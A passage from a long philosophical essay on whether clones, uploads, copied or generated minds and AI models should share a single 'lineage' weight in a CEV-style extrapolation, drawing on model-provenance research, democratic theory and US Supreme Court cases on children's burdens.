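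Suppose an admirer steals a singer's hairbrush and pays a clinic to make a thousand clones of her. The singer is both source and template, and the admirer is the commissioner. If the singer is the founder and her lineage's share is conserved, she and the clones get 1/1,001 each, so the theft deprives her of nearly all her influence. If the admirer is the founder, he shares his own unit with the clones and the singer keeps hers. That seems clearly better, at least when the source didn't consent.

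One could also regard a clone as the singer's late-born twin, because both get their genes from the singer's parents in the same proportions. Under the fractional rule for two-parent families, the choice between daughter and twin makes no difference if the singer's parents are the founders. But if she is a founder herself, the clones share her unit only if they count as her daughters, because as her sisters they have no founder to inherit from.

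With edited embryos, the template can differ from the source and the commissioner. Suppose a thousand couples each have one child using the same specification from a clinic's catalogue. Each couple is both source and commissioner, so if either role defines the founder, every parent and child has a weight of 2/3 under the fractional rule. If the specification is the founder, the thousand children share one unit and have 0.001 each. This might be reasonable if the edits made the children obedient to the clinic's owner, but it would be absurd if the edits only prevented heart disease, since a health service that offered them to everyone would put a whole generation into one lineage.

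Eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory would allow stranger arrangements. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown in a dish, but work with human cells is much less advanced. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs whose nuclei had been removed. About 9 percent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, but they had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected to need at least another decade of research before clinical trials.

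If the technique works, four people could have a child together. Two couples would each make an embryo, and a laboratory would grow an egg from one embryo and sperm from the other. The child's genetic parents would be those embryos, which were never born. The fractional rule still works here, since each of the four adults supplies a quarter of the child's ancestry. If a conserved share passes from parent to child instead, we would first have to decide whether an embryo can hold weight.

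A founder could also buy skin samples from a thousand strangers, grow an egg from each and fertilise them all with his own sperm. The fractional rule would limit him as little as it limits a man with a thousand partners, because the children would get nearly all their weight from the people who sold the skin, who may not have known it would be used to make children. If the rule instead counts whoever commissions the children as the founder of their lineage, they share his single unit.

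As with adoption, where we start counting a lineage depends on the reason for the cap. We should count from the commissioner if the cap is meant to stop people from manufacturing supporters, and from the template if it is meant to discount shared values. In ordinary families, the source of the genetic material matters mainly because the people who supply it also decide to have the child. But the commissioner can be hard to identify. If a government pays for fertility treatment, we presumably don't want to count the health minister as the founder of every child born from it, so paying can't be enough to make someone the commissioner.

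### One upload, one share

Uploads are easier to assign to a lineage, because the source and the template are the same person, who often orders the copies as well. RogerDearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, proposed counting only "the original biological individual". The upload inherits that person's vote if the scan destroys the brain, and shares it with them if they survive. Any further copies share the same vote.

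Dearnaley reached this rule by ruling out the alternatives. Uploads would have human desires and would resent being slaves or second-class citizens. People who expected this treatment would refuse to upload, or would campaign for upload rights while they were still alive. A society therefore has to prevent uploading or give uploads rights close to those of other people. But if every copy had a full vote, people could gain votes by copying themselves. Counting the original avoids both problems and, he argued, suits the human sense of fairness, which works when the people involved want similar things and there is an agreed way to count them.

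He meant the single share to cover human rights and moral worth as well as the vote, although one could divide the vote without dividing the rest. He didn't specify how the copies would divide the share. They might give all of it to one copy, split it, or agree on how to use it together. Splitting is simplest in an extrapolation, because weights are divisible and the copies don't have to agree on anything.

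The rule conserves a line's total share only for uploads. Each newborn child gets a full share, so the rule doesn't limit a founder with a thousand biological children. It might not limit uploads either. A later post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025), mentions that uploads could have frozen sperm or eggs, which would let them add full shares to their line by having biological children.

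Dearnaley based the rule partly on the belief that a technologically advanced society has to be fairly equal, because even a few resentful people with technical skills could do enormous damage. One reader liked the idea of giving people a say because they could commit sabotage, but wondered whether it applies to uploads, since someone could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often. This is a good objection to the argument from sabotage, but it doesn't affect the argument from fairness, which CEV mostly relies on to justify including people who can't threaten anyone.

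The rule also depends on knowing which person an upload copies. Dearnaley allowed for uploads made without scanning every neuron, perhaps by training a model on general human behaviour and then adjusting it to imitate one person. Nearly all the training data for such an upload would come from other people. If it imitates its subject well, it presumably shares that person's vote, but a crude imitation built from somebody's old emails shouldn't get half of that vote.

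### Twins and copies that drift apart

Dearnaley restated the rule in December 2025 and answered the objection that identical twins are also copies of a kind. He would hand out shares at birth, along with citizenship, so each twin would get one. He pointed out that nobody has ever suggested twins should share one person's moral weight, but also that we have never had to worry about people making a million twins to win a vote. He thought this worry would become real if people could clone themselves and raise the clones to adulthood in much less than 18 years.

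So twins and uploads are treated differently because of when they split, not how alike they are. Suppose a woman uploads at 30 and makes a second copy, and the two copies then live separately for 60 years. Each has half a share, or a third if the woman herself is still alive, even though the copies have spent two thirds of their lives as different people and may disagree about nearly everything. Identical twins who have lived together all their lives have a full share each.

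This is hard on the copies, but restoring their weight as they diverge would have the same weakness as a waiting period, since a founder could make the copies early. Dearnaley's answer was that any method of making new people with full shares must not be much faster, cheaper or more predictable in its effect on votes than having a child and raising it to adulthood. He didn't think the law had to ban methods that fail this test, as long as they were slow, expensive and uncertain enough that nobody would use them to pack an electorate.

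CEV counts newborns, so the relevant delay would be nine months instead of 18 years. Copies that take decades to diverge would easily pass on speed. They might still fail on cost, and a founder who chose his copies' surroundings carefully could perhaps predict what most of them would come to want.

Dearnaley also expected that copies could merge again after anything from minutes to months apart, in which case their shares would simply add up.

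### Hanson's clans

The economist Robin Hanson also grouped people by their biological original, though he was forecasting an economy, not dividing votes. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), brain emulations do nearly all the work. Employers get the best results by copying the most productive people, so most of the population is copied from perhaps a thousand humans. The copies of one human form a clan, which Hanson expected to act as an organisation with a shared reputation and pooled money.

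In a discussion of the book, readers considered whether a clan is more like a person or a family. One reader had imagined that copies exchange memories, which would make a clan a single person doing many things at once. Hanson assumed that copies share only memories from before they split, and the reader then agreed that a clan was closer to a family. A commenter also noted that large families still receive charity if their living members are poor, so a cap on a clan's votes needn't extend to its members' income.

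Hanson's forecast shows how severe Dearnaley's rule could be. A thousand clans would have a thousand shares, whether they contained a million copies or a trillion. Alongside 8.3 billion biological humans, the clans would hold about one part in 8.3 million of the total weight, so the copies, who would be nearly everyone in the world, would have almost no influence on its future. They would exist because employers wanted workers, not because anybody was trying to rig a count. Treating the employers as founders would leave many copies with even less weight, since all the copies a firm had ordered, even from different clans, would share the weight of one owner.

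### Minds with no original

Dearnaley also considered software that generates new human minds, much as image generators produce faces of people who don't exist. These minds have no biological original, so they have no share to inherit. He would not give them new shares unless making them was about as slow, costly and unpredictable as raising a child.

We could try to find them ancestors by treating everyone whose data trained the software as a source. Suppose the software learned from a million people, all still alive, and each of them supplies a millionth of every new mind's ancestry. Under the fractional rule, *n* new minds have a total weight of

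*n*/(1 + *n*/1,000,000)

The first new mind gets a weight of almost exactly 1, which looks reasonable. A million new minds get 500,000 between them, and each original person's weight falls from 1 to 1/2. A trillion new minds get all but about one of the million units. The rule still keeps the total weight from exceeding a million, but whoever runs the software can take nearly all the influence from the people whose data it used.

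Counting each lineage from the commissioner prevents this. A person who orders a trillion minds shares one unit of weight with them, and the people in the training data lose no weight. The drawback is that a mind's weight then depends entirely on who happened to order it and how many others that person ordered.

### One share for each AI model

Today's language models are also minds, or something like minds, without a biological original. Whether they belong in the extrapolation base at all is a separate question. Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that they have no claim to moral weight because they are tools and did not evolve, whereas uploads inherit evolved human drives. But in early 2026 a commenter on the post proposed a rule for AI models that closely resembles Dearnaley's rule for uploads.

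The commenter thought most people would find it unfair to give equal votes to beings that can copy themselves at will, including human uploads. The difficulty of counting copies therefore doesn't show that AI models in particular should have no weight. Under one alternative, "each distinct human-created model gets 'one share'" to divide among all its instances and successors. The commenter called even this "plausibly much too generous," but far from a disaster that kills everybody.

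Dearnaley wasn't sure what the proposal involved. He asked whether AIs would receive a fixed fraction of the universe's resources, to be divided if they copied themselves, and what would stop them from taking the rest if they were much more capable than humans. He agreed that copying makes fairness difficult for AI, but his main concern was that people should not build powerful systems that want moral weight. He argued that a well-aligned AI would decline moral weight and, if somebody insisted, would ask for its share to go to the sum of all human interests, which would leave everything as it was.

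His question about enforcement would be decisive if the models were bargaining with humanity over resources, but it matters less in CEV. There, the system doing the extrapolation applies the weights, so if it works as intended, a model can't get a larger share by being powerful. A more basic problem with the commenter's proposal here is that nobody knows how to count "distinct" models or recognise their "successors."

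Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). If each repository counted as a distinct model and got one share, as each person would, models would have 0.035 percent as much weight as 8.3 billion people. Bin Adil and Aamir's paper, *modelDNA*, compares models with a reference set of 37 foundation models, the large models from which people build others. If those were the only founders and each lineage got one share, models would have 37 shares, nearly 80,000 times fewer than if each repository got one. The number of repositories could also grow very quickly, because publishing another costs almost nothing.

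Successor models are no easier to assign to a lineage. Dearnaley wondered whether Anthropic's Claude 3 had died when newer versions replaced it or was "still alive, well, and just a little more experienced" as Claude 4.5. He took the lack of a clear answer as a sign that ideas about living things don't apply to AI. Applying a lineage cap requires deciding whether the two models share a lineage, but not whether the older one survived. They have the same commissioner, but whether they have the same template depends on how Anthropic made the newer one.

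### Why a model can have several ancestors

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. The simplest kind of descent is fine-tuning, in which somebody trains a finished model further on new data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, a 2026 paper, assumes that every model except the first has exactly one parent and that no model in the tree is missing. Under those conditions, a lineage cap would be as easy to apply to models as to clones.

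Real models often break both conditions. People merge models by averaging their parameters. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 descendants and relatives of one model, Qwen 2.5-7B, some with a single parent and others merged from several. Parentage is also poorly recorded. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

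Researchers can sometimes identify a merged model's parents from its parameters. Merging is roughly a weighted average, so Bin Adil and Aamir looked for the mixture of candidate parents that best fit the merged model. They estimated the proportions of Monarch-7B's three parents as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from a small sample of its parameters. The model's published recipe gives 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

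These proportions could serve as fractions of ancestry in the fractional rule. If the three parents are the founders, remain in use and have no other descendants, Monarch-7B gets a small part of each one's unit, for a total weight of about 0.75. As in human families, the result depends on which generation we treat as the founders. Monarch's ancestors all descend from one foundation model, Mistral 7B, and if we count from Mistral, Monarch shares a single unit with its parents and everything else that people have made from Mistral.

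Some merges have no human counterpart. Developers can take what one model learned in fine-tuning and subtract it from another model, which gives the first model a negative proportion in the mixture. A fractional rule would then have to interpret a negative share of ancestry. The method also depends on knowing which candidate ancestors to try. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a descendant of Monarch against its grandparents and left out its true parent, the calculation assigned 44 percent of the model to one grandparent.

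Distillation is harder still. A developer starts with random parameters and trains a new model to imitate an existing one's outputs, so the student may behave much like its teacher without inheriting any of its parameters. Two developers who train on the same text may also end up with similar models without copying each other. Distillation resembles upbringing more than birth. A cap on shared values would have to count it, but one on copied parameters would not.

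### Testing whether one model descends from another

Researchers have developed tests of descent mostly to enforce licences and trace faulty models. Some tests need only the models' outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspected parent and child the same random fragments of text and record how often both choose the same next word or part of a word. They infer descent if the parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every unrelated control model does.

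Other tests examine the parameters. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that many units inside a model can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. If two models started from separate random parameters, the fifth unit of one has no particular reason to resemble the fifth unit of the other. They match each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, and if the matches follow the original order, the models almost certainly share a starting point. Somebody could hide a model's origin by shuffling its units, so the paper includes a second test that lines the units up first.

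*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures a distance between models, even when they differ in size and shape. The table gives the error rates of four methods, each tested on its own set of models, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

| Study | What it examines | Errors | How it treats a distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Outputs of over 600 models | 5–10% of reported links wrong, 10–20% of true links missed | May report descent |
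| Zhu and colleagues | Parameters of 21 models | None of 69 related pairs missed | Independent |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Sampled parameters of 15 models | None of 13 parents missed, no false links in 107 comparisons | Unrelated |
| Ritch | Parameters, in 150 pairs of models | 3.3% of related pairs missed when 1% of unrelated pairs pass | Unrelated |

The results are good enough for many licensing disputes, but a lineage cap would need greater accuracy because a model wrongly placed in a large lineage could lose nearly all its weight. Finding no errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3 percent. Even at an error rate of 1 percent, comparing each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million models with one model it didn't descend from would produce about 29,000 false links.

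Nikolić and colleagues found that their test wrongly reported descent more often when they used more fragments of text, because it began to detect resemblances unrelated to descent. Two medical models developed separately, for example, may give similar answers simply because both are about medicine. With only four control models chosen at random from a varied collection, more than 90 percent of the links that the test reported were wrong.

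The methods can also differ on what counts as descent. Meta made its small model Llama 3.2-1B by cutting down the larger Llama 3.1-8B and then training it at length to imitate bigger models. Zhu and colleagues could identify which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from. But by Ritch's measure the two models are 1.565 apart, almost as far as completely unrelated models, which would be about 1.571 apart. The smaller model would therefore belong to the larger one's lineage under Zhu and colleagues' test but start a new lineage under Ritch's.

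Ritch also followed two training runs that began with identical parameters and used nearly the same text. The distance between them grew from 0 to 1.46 after 4,000 steps of training and 1.55 by the end. The models remain related under Zhu and colleagues' definition however long they train, because they had the same random start, but by Ritch's measure they had become almost unrelated. The same choice between shared origin and current similarity arises for copies of an upload that have lived apart for decades, though AI models may diverge this much in only a few days.

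Another approach would allow several ancestors from the start. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a set of related models and includes every true one with a chosen level of confidence. This test suits a fractional rule better than a search for a single parent does, but applying the rule would still require knowing how much each ancestor contributed. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of whether one model is independent of another, but they require the original developer's training data, which companies may not want to disclose.

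Grouping AI models by who commissioned them may be more practical. A company generally knows which models it trained, and all of them could share one unit of weight, whether they were produced by fine-tuning, merging, distillation or some combination. This would put unrelated models from one company in the same lineage and separate a model from the models elsewhere that most closely imitate it, so it would not work as a way to give similar models less weight.

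## Equal moral standing and unequal influence

Whether we group people by parent, template or commissioner, a lineage cap gives some of them less weight than others because of how they came to exist. Many people would call that discrimination. Their objection has three steps:

1. Members of large lineages have the same moral standing as everyone else.
2. People with equal moral standing should have equal weight in the decisions they share.
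3. A lineage cap is therefore wrong, because it gives members of large lineages less weight than others.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a defender of caps has to reject one of them. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely regard giving equal weight to each individual's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. The paper cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who started from the judgement that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth." But Dahl's conclusion was about people's good, which is different from their influence. For example, parents can care equally about all their children without giving a toddler a say in the family's finances.

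### Same mind, different origin

The first premise is hard to deny when applied to human beings. Shulman and Bostrom support it with the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which comes from a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Under this principle, a being's origin does not affect its moral status, so two minds that work the same way and have the same experiences matter equally. A companion principle covers beings that differ only in their substrate, the material that implements their minds. A founder's thousandth child therefore has the same standing as an only child with a similar mind, and a copy of an upload has the same standing as the upload.

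These principles cover less than their names suggest. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that someone who thinks only biological neurons can be conscious could accept the substrate principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. Neither principle covers an AI model that works very differently from a human brain. The first premise is therefore more secure for children, clones and uploads than for AI models.

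*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) mentions a possible exception, the philosopher Mary Ann Warren's view that babies and pets have a higher status than their own capacities would give them because of their relationships with people. This view doesn't support caps, because in Warren's theory a person with ordinary human capacities already has full status and can't lose it by having many siblings.

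Bostrom and Shulman argue, however, that beings with equal status may sometimes be treated unequally. A younger patient may have a stronger claim to a life-saving treatment than an older one because she will benefit more. Parents may owe more to their own children than to other people's. And there may be practical reasons to limit the political power of "copies resulting from illegal mass-replication," both to discourage people from making such copies and to reduce the damage the copies do.

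Only the last example supports a cap. The younger patient has more to gain from the treatment, but an only child has no more to gain from a good future than an eleventh child does. Even the last example concerns copies made illegally, whereas most parents of large families have broken no law. Bostrom and Shulman also claim more broadly, covering legal copies, that once it is possible to manufacture dependable supporters for any cause, a society has to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who may make such minds. Dr. Evil's copies fit this description, but ordinary parents can't produce children who reliably support anything.

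### Sharing votes with one's duplicates

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any special rule about digital minds by asking whether we could endorse the same rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. In their example, people can make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. At one baby every five minutes, a single reactor would produce about 105,000 a year. Shulman and Bostrom expect societies would restrict reproduction, since a few irresponsible people could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or apply for permits under a quota.

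Now suppose that people could also make exact duplicates of themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect countries would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones." For example, people who made duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. If we would accept that rule for humans, we may also accept a similar rule for digital minds that can duplicate themselves. The argument doesn't assume that digital minds matter less, so it is consistent with both non-discrimination principles.

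One weakness is that predicting what societies would do doesn't show that they would be right to do it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often defended privileges that later generations found indefensible. Still, sharing votes with duplicates seems fair. If a woman decides on Monday to split her vote with a copy, both of them remember on Tuesday that they agreed to it, and we already hold people to agreements they made years ago. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that several instances of an AI could similarly have collective rights and responsibilities, because they may resemble each other more closely than a person resembles their much younger self.

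This reason doesn't apply to children, who share no memories with their parents and can't have agreed to anything before they existed. We don't normally hold children to their parents' promises. In the reactor example, Shulman and Bostrom put the burden on the prospective parents, through bonds and permits, and don't propose giving each child only a fraction of a vote. Extended to large human families, their argument therefore supports limits on having children more directly than it supports a lineage cap.

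Memory matters here, not genes. The singer's clones, grown from DNA on a stolen hairbrush, remember nothing of her life, so their position is like that of children. If an employer copies an upload without asking, the copies have all of the original's memories, but no memory of agreeing to share a vote. Even genuine agreement may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman warn against relying on engineered consent, or on the consent of an unusually compliant individual who makes huge numbers of copies. A founder could choose to copy someone who would be happy with a billionth of a vote.

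### Weight in the decision and care in the outcome

A person with little weight need not have a bad life. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a community has to consider, from participants, who help make its decisions. Ordinary adults are both. Many people who want us to consider animals' interests would treat animals only as stakeholders, though others want to interpret what animals communicate and include them as participants too. Under a lineage cap of 1, a founder's thousand children could all be full stakeholders while each had only about a thousandth of a participant's weight.

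This separation isn't automatic. Suppose that an AI divides a store of food between an only child and ten siblings by adding up weighted utilities, and a cap of 1 gives each sibling a weight of 1/10. If each person cares only about their own share, and their utility is proportional to its square root, the only child gets 91 percent of the food and each sibling gets 0.9 percent, so less weight means less care. But if all eleven people cared equally about how well everyone ate, the AI would divide the food equally, whatever their weights. People's extrapolated volitions probably lie somewhere in between, and it would be reckless to let the siblings' food depend on how much the only child cares about them.

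It would be safer to guarantee everyone a minimum first and use weights only to decide about the rest. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several possible minimums, including access to "at least a fantastically good life" and a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Giving a quadrillionth to each of 8.3 billion people would take about one part in 120,000 of those resources, leaving nearly everything to be decided by weight.

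A small share of a very rich universe could be enough for an excellent life. Shulman and Bostrom think that if humanity received 0.01 percent of all resources and digital minds received the rest, this might be at least 90 percent as good for humans as receiving everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they don't explain this figure, and suggests that they may be assuming extra resources matter less to people who already have plenty. That is plausible for food and housing but much less so for wishes about the world as a whole, so a guaranteed minimum would not fully compensate somebody whose volition was given less weight.

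A minimum for each person has the same loophole as the headcount rule. If copies qualify for it, Dr. Evil's trillion copies could claim a thousandth of the universe's resources, and a quadrillion copies could claim everything. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds reproduce quickly and have the same claim as humans, an equal payment might have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

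*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Disabled people already receive benefits that others don't, and few people consider this unfair. A government could therefore pay humans more because they need more. This is a good reply to the worry about equal payments, but neither it nor a cap on weight limits the number of claimants, so a society that guarantees everyone's welfare may still have to restrict copying.

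### Whether copies share one unit of moral worth

Under Dearnaley's rule in *3. Uploading*, by contrast, an upload's copies share one unit of moral worth as well as one vote, so any sum of utilities counts them only once. This makes sense if moral worth works like a vote. A government that maximized total utility and gave each copy a full unit would direct resources towards whoever had copied themselves the most.

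But moral worth also affects how bad it is to hurt somebody. Suppose a kidnapper steals an upload, makes 999 copies and tortures all thousand. If they share one unit of moral worth equally, this is no worse than torturing the original alone, and torturing one of the thousand is only a thousandth as bad, which can't be right. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. Torturing all thousand would then be a thousand times as bad as torturing one. It may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same person, as Shulman and Bostrom note, but the additional pain is bad in either case.

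A commenter later objected to Dearnaley's talk of "granting" moral weight, arguing that moral standing isn't something anyone grants. In the commenter's view, whether a being matters is a fact relative to one's values, and we can't conclude that it doesn't matter just because the consequences would be inconvenient. Dearnaley replied that this is true within a single ethical system, but that a society choosing between systems has to decide which beings to count.

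His reply justifies the word "grant" but not the single unit of moral worth. A society could divide the vote among copies while leaving their moral standing intact, so that nobody's pain would count for less. This would prevent people from gaining votes by making copies, which was Dearnaley's main worry about them.

### Power in proportion to stakes

In its simplest form, the second premise is false. Residents of neighboring towns have the same moral standing, but they don't vote on each other's bus routes. Partly because of cases like this, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much a decision affects their interests. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule people who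 are greatly affected, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider disrespectful.

They support the principle with a theorem. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well option *x* serves person *i*'s interests, and let *f* be a function that gives extra importance to improvements for people who are badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, person *i*'s vote has a weight of

|*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|

If everybody votes for the option that serves them better, the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*ᵢ) wins, because the votes on each side add up to what that side would gain from winning.

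Suppose a dam would benefit an only child by 2 units and harm each of ten siblings by 1 unit. If votes are weighted by stakes and *f* is ignored, the siblings defeat the dam by 10 to 2. If a cap cut each sibling's vote to a tenth, the only child would win by 2 to 1, although the dam would do five times as much harm as good. The formula does not depend on how many siblings a person has, so proportionality does not support a cap.

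Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that only the effect on a person's interests should determine the weight of their vote. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to one person and very little to the other two. Each person supports only the proposal that matters most to them. All three proposals fail by 2 to 1 if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted, which gives everyone more control over their own life.

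They contrast this with a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same fixed amount of voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. This resembles a fixed share for each lineage, but people divide their power among decisions, not with their children, so nobody loses power when a sibling is born. The proposal therefore rules out capping a lineage's total influence too.

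Everyone has an enormous stake in the future that CEV would shape, and nobody can withdraw from it. CEV therefore falls under a more careful version of the second premise, which is that people with equal standing and equal stakes should have equal weight. This version avoids the two-towns counterexample and is much harder for a defender of caps to reject.

Digital minds, however, might have much larger stakes than humans. Shulman and Bostrom think such minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. If we measured stakes by the amount of experience that a decision affects, 8.3 million copies running a thousand times faster than humans would match all 8.3 billion people. Under a principle that protects large families, Dr. Evil would thus need only a thousandth as many copies for his trick. Brighouse and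 Fleurbaey don't count strong feelings alone as a stake, so he couldn't succeed just by making his copies care intensely, but faster copies might actually have more to lose.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also suggest a way to stop founders from gaining power through young children without reducing the children's share. When people can't represent their own interests, trustees should use those people's share of power on their behalf, but the trustees need not be the parents. On the main political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread the representation of children equally over the whole electorate, so a parent of ten would have no more power than a parent of one. CEV has less need of this arrangement because it would extrapolate each child's own volition. The arrangement also would not limit a founder whose children had grown up.

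### An equal say that people can see

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a more direct defence of equal power. His principle of public equality requires institutions to advance everyone's interests equally, and ordinary people must be able to see that they do, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality* explains. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) identifies the reason this matters as central to his argument: people have to share a world despite their disagreements and the limits of human understanding. An equal say in collective decisions is a form of equality that everyone can recognise. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano bases liberal rights and an economic minimum on the same principle.

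A lineage cap does badly by this standard. Somebody with a weight of 1/10 can easily see that a stranger has ten times as much, but has to follow a long argument about copying and compounding growth to understand why. Extrapolation might weaken Christiano's case by removing some of the misunderstandings that make a visible rule necessary. But hardly anybody could check an AI's calculations, so a weight of 1 for each person might be one of the few parts of the procedure that the public could recognise as fair.

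The headcount rule also has a difficulty in this theory. Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, holds that a democracy loses some of its authority if it creates persistent minorities. If a trillion copies always voted together, the rest of humanity would be such a minority. This is a reason to limit what the copies may do to everyone else, but not yet a reason to reduce anybody's vote. Christiano's theory already contains suitable limits, namely rights and a guaranteed minimum.

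Charles Beitz's *Political Equality* (1989) leaves more room for a cap. Beitz bases political equality on the moral idea that people should take part in politics on terms each of them could reasonably accept. An eleventh sibling could probably accept a slightly lower weight if that stopped a trillion copies from outvoting her. She would have much less reason to accept a tenth of a vote just to protect others from families of eleven.

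*Democracy, Domination and the Distribution of Power* considers replacing the ideal of equal power with non-domination, under which inequalities matter if they are severe enough for some people to dominate others. Non-domination favours a cap more strongly. Among 8.3 billion people, somebody with a weight of 1 can't dominate somebody with a weight of 1/1,000, because neither can decide anything alone. Without a cap, a founder with a trillion obedient copies could dominate everyone.

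### Rank by birth

A cap also resembles a caste system, because a person's parentage determines their influence. Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that much of our political thinking comes from a concern that nobody should stand above or below anybody else. Viehoff (2019) quotes Kolodny's examples of attributes that can make some people generally attract more consideration than others in *Power and Equality*, and the first two are race and lineage.

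Kolodny considers unequal power less troubling if people can leave the relationship, as they can leave a church or a job, or if the powerful act as agents for everyone else, as members of parliament should. Neither exception applies to a cap, because nobody can leave their lineage or the future that the AI creates, and people without siblings do not act as agents for people from larger families. In *Replies*, Kolodny describes equal influence as a natural remedy for some kinds of inferiority. By that reasoning, a cap would contribute to such inferiority by making influence unequal.

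Viehoff doubts that unequal power in itself makes anyone inferior. He compares two societies. In the first, doctors on duty can park where others can't, and drivers are expected to move aside for their flashing lights. The second gives lords nearly identical privileges for their carriages. Only the lords' privileges mark superior rank, because the two societies justify them differently. Doctors have theirs because this serves everybody's interests, counted equally, while lords have theirs because their society thinks they matter more.

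The same can be true of political power. In another of Viehoff's examples, a member of a nomadic tribe happens to meet someone from a rival tribe and negotiates hunting rules that will bind her people for years. They follow the rules because they may not get another chance to negotiate. She has had far more power than anyone else in the tribe, and the others may have reasons to complain, but she has not become their social superior.

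To pass Viehoff's test, a cap would therefore need a justification that counts everyone's interests equally, and one is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, democratic equality can mean only one vote per person, or it can also cover how people deliberate and build coalitions. If Dr. Evil can manufacture a coalition while everyone else has to persuade people, there is a large inequality between him and them even when each person has one vote. A cap reduces that inequality, and it also protects members of large lineages from still larger ones. It need not imply that an only child matters more than a child with ten siblings.

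The size of the cap determines whether people could believe this justification. A high cap on copies of an upload clearly guards against a takeover. A cap of 1 that gives two sisters half a weight each protects nobody, and the sisters might reasonably suspect that society valued small families more. By Viehoff's account, the cap would then be an objectionable form of rank, even if its designer meant no insult.

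Viehoff also distinguishes equality as a baseline from equality as an ideal. If equal power is only a baseline, a good enough reason to depart from it leaves nothing to regret. If it is an ideal, something of value is lost even when unequal power is justified, and we should look for a remedy that keeps everyone's weight equal. Restricting the mass production of supporters would keep weights equal, but it only works before the supporters exist. Once a founder has made a trillion copies, the AI can leave them at full weight, reduce their weight or exclude them, and only leaving them at full weight treats their votes as equal.

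## Whether a cap wrongs the members of large families

An eleventh child might accept that a cap serves a serious purpose and still feel wronged by it. She didn't choose to have ten siblings, and she may disagree with her parents about almost everything. People from small families have a complaint too, because without a cap every child born to another family slightly reduces their share of the total weight.

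### Paying for a parent's choice

A cap gives children in a large family less weight because of something their parents did. American law has a well-known principle against this, developed in cases about children born outside marriage. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1972). Henry Stokes had died of an injury at work in Louisiana, leaving four children from his marriage and two with Willie Mae Weber, whom he had not married. Louisiana treated Weber's children as a lower class of dependants, who could claim compensation only if the other four did not use up the maximum. The four used it up, so Weber's two got nothing. The Court struck the rule down. It reasoned that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility, that "no child is responsible for his birth," and that penalising the child is an unjust and ineffective way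 to deter the parent.

In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to schooling. Texas had refused to pay school districts for teaching children who could not show they were in the country legally. The parents could have obeyed the law, but the children could "affect neither their parents' conduct nor their own status." An eleventh child is in much the same position, since she can't change how many siblings she has.

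Neither case forbids caps as such. Louisiana law already had one, under which three or more children shared 65 percent of a dead worker's wages, however many there were. In *Weber*, the U.S. Supreme Court left that cap alone and objected to the way the children had to share. A year later, the Court described *Weber* as a ruling that a state may not exclude illegitimate children from "sharing equally with other children." The case therefore counts more clearly against caps that rank siblings, such as the shrinking series that gives a tenth member a billionth of the founder's weight, than against an equal split.

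The closest real parallel to a lineage cap is a threshold cap in dollars, which a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970). Maryland limited one kind of welfare to $250 a month per family. By the state's own calculation, Mrs. Williams and her eight children needed $296.15. They got $250, or about $28 each instead of $33. The majority thought the cap gave people a reason to work and kept families on welfare roughly level with families on the minimum wage. They also thought large families could manage on less per person because they share costs.

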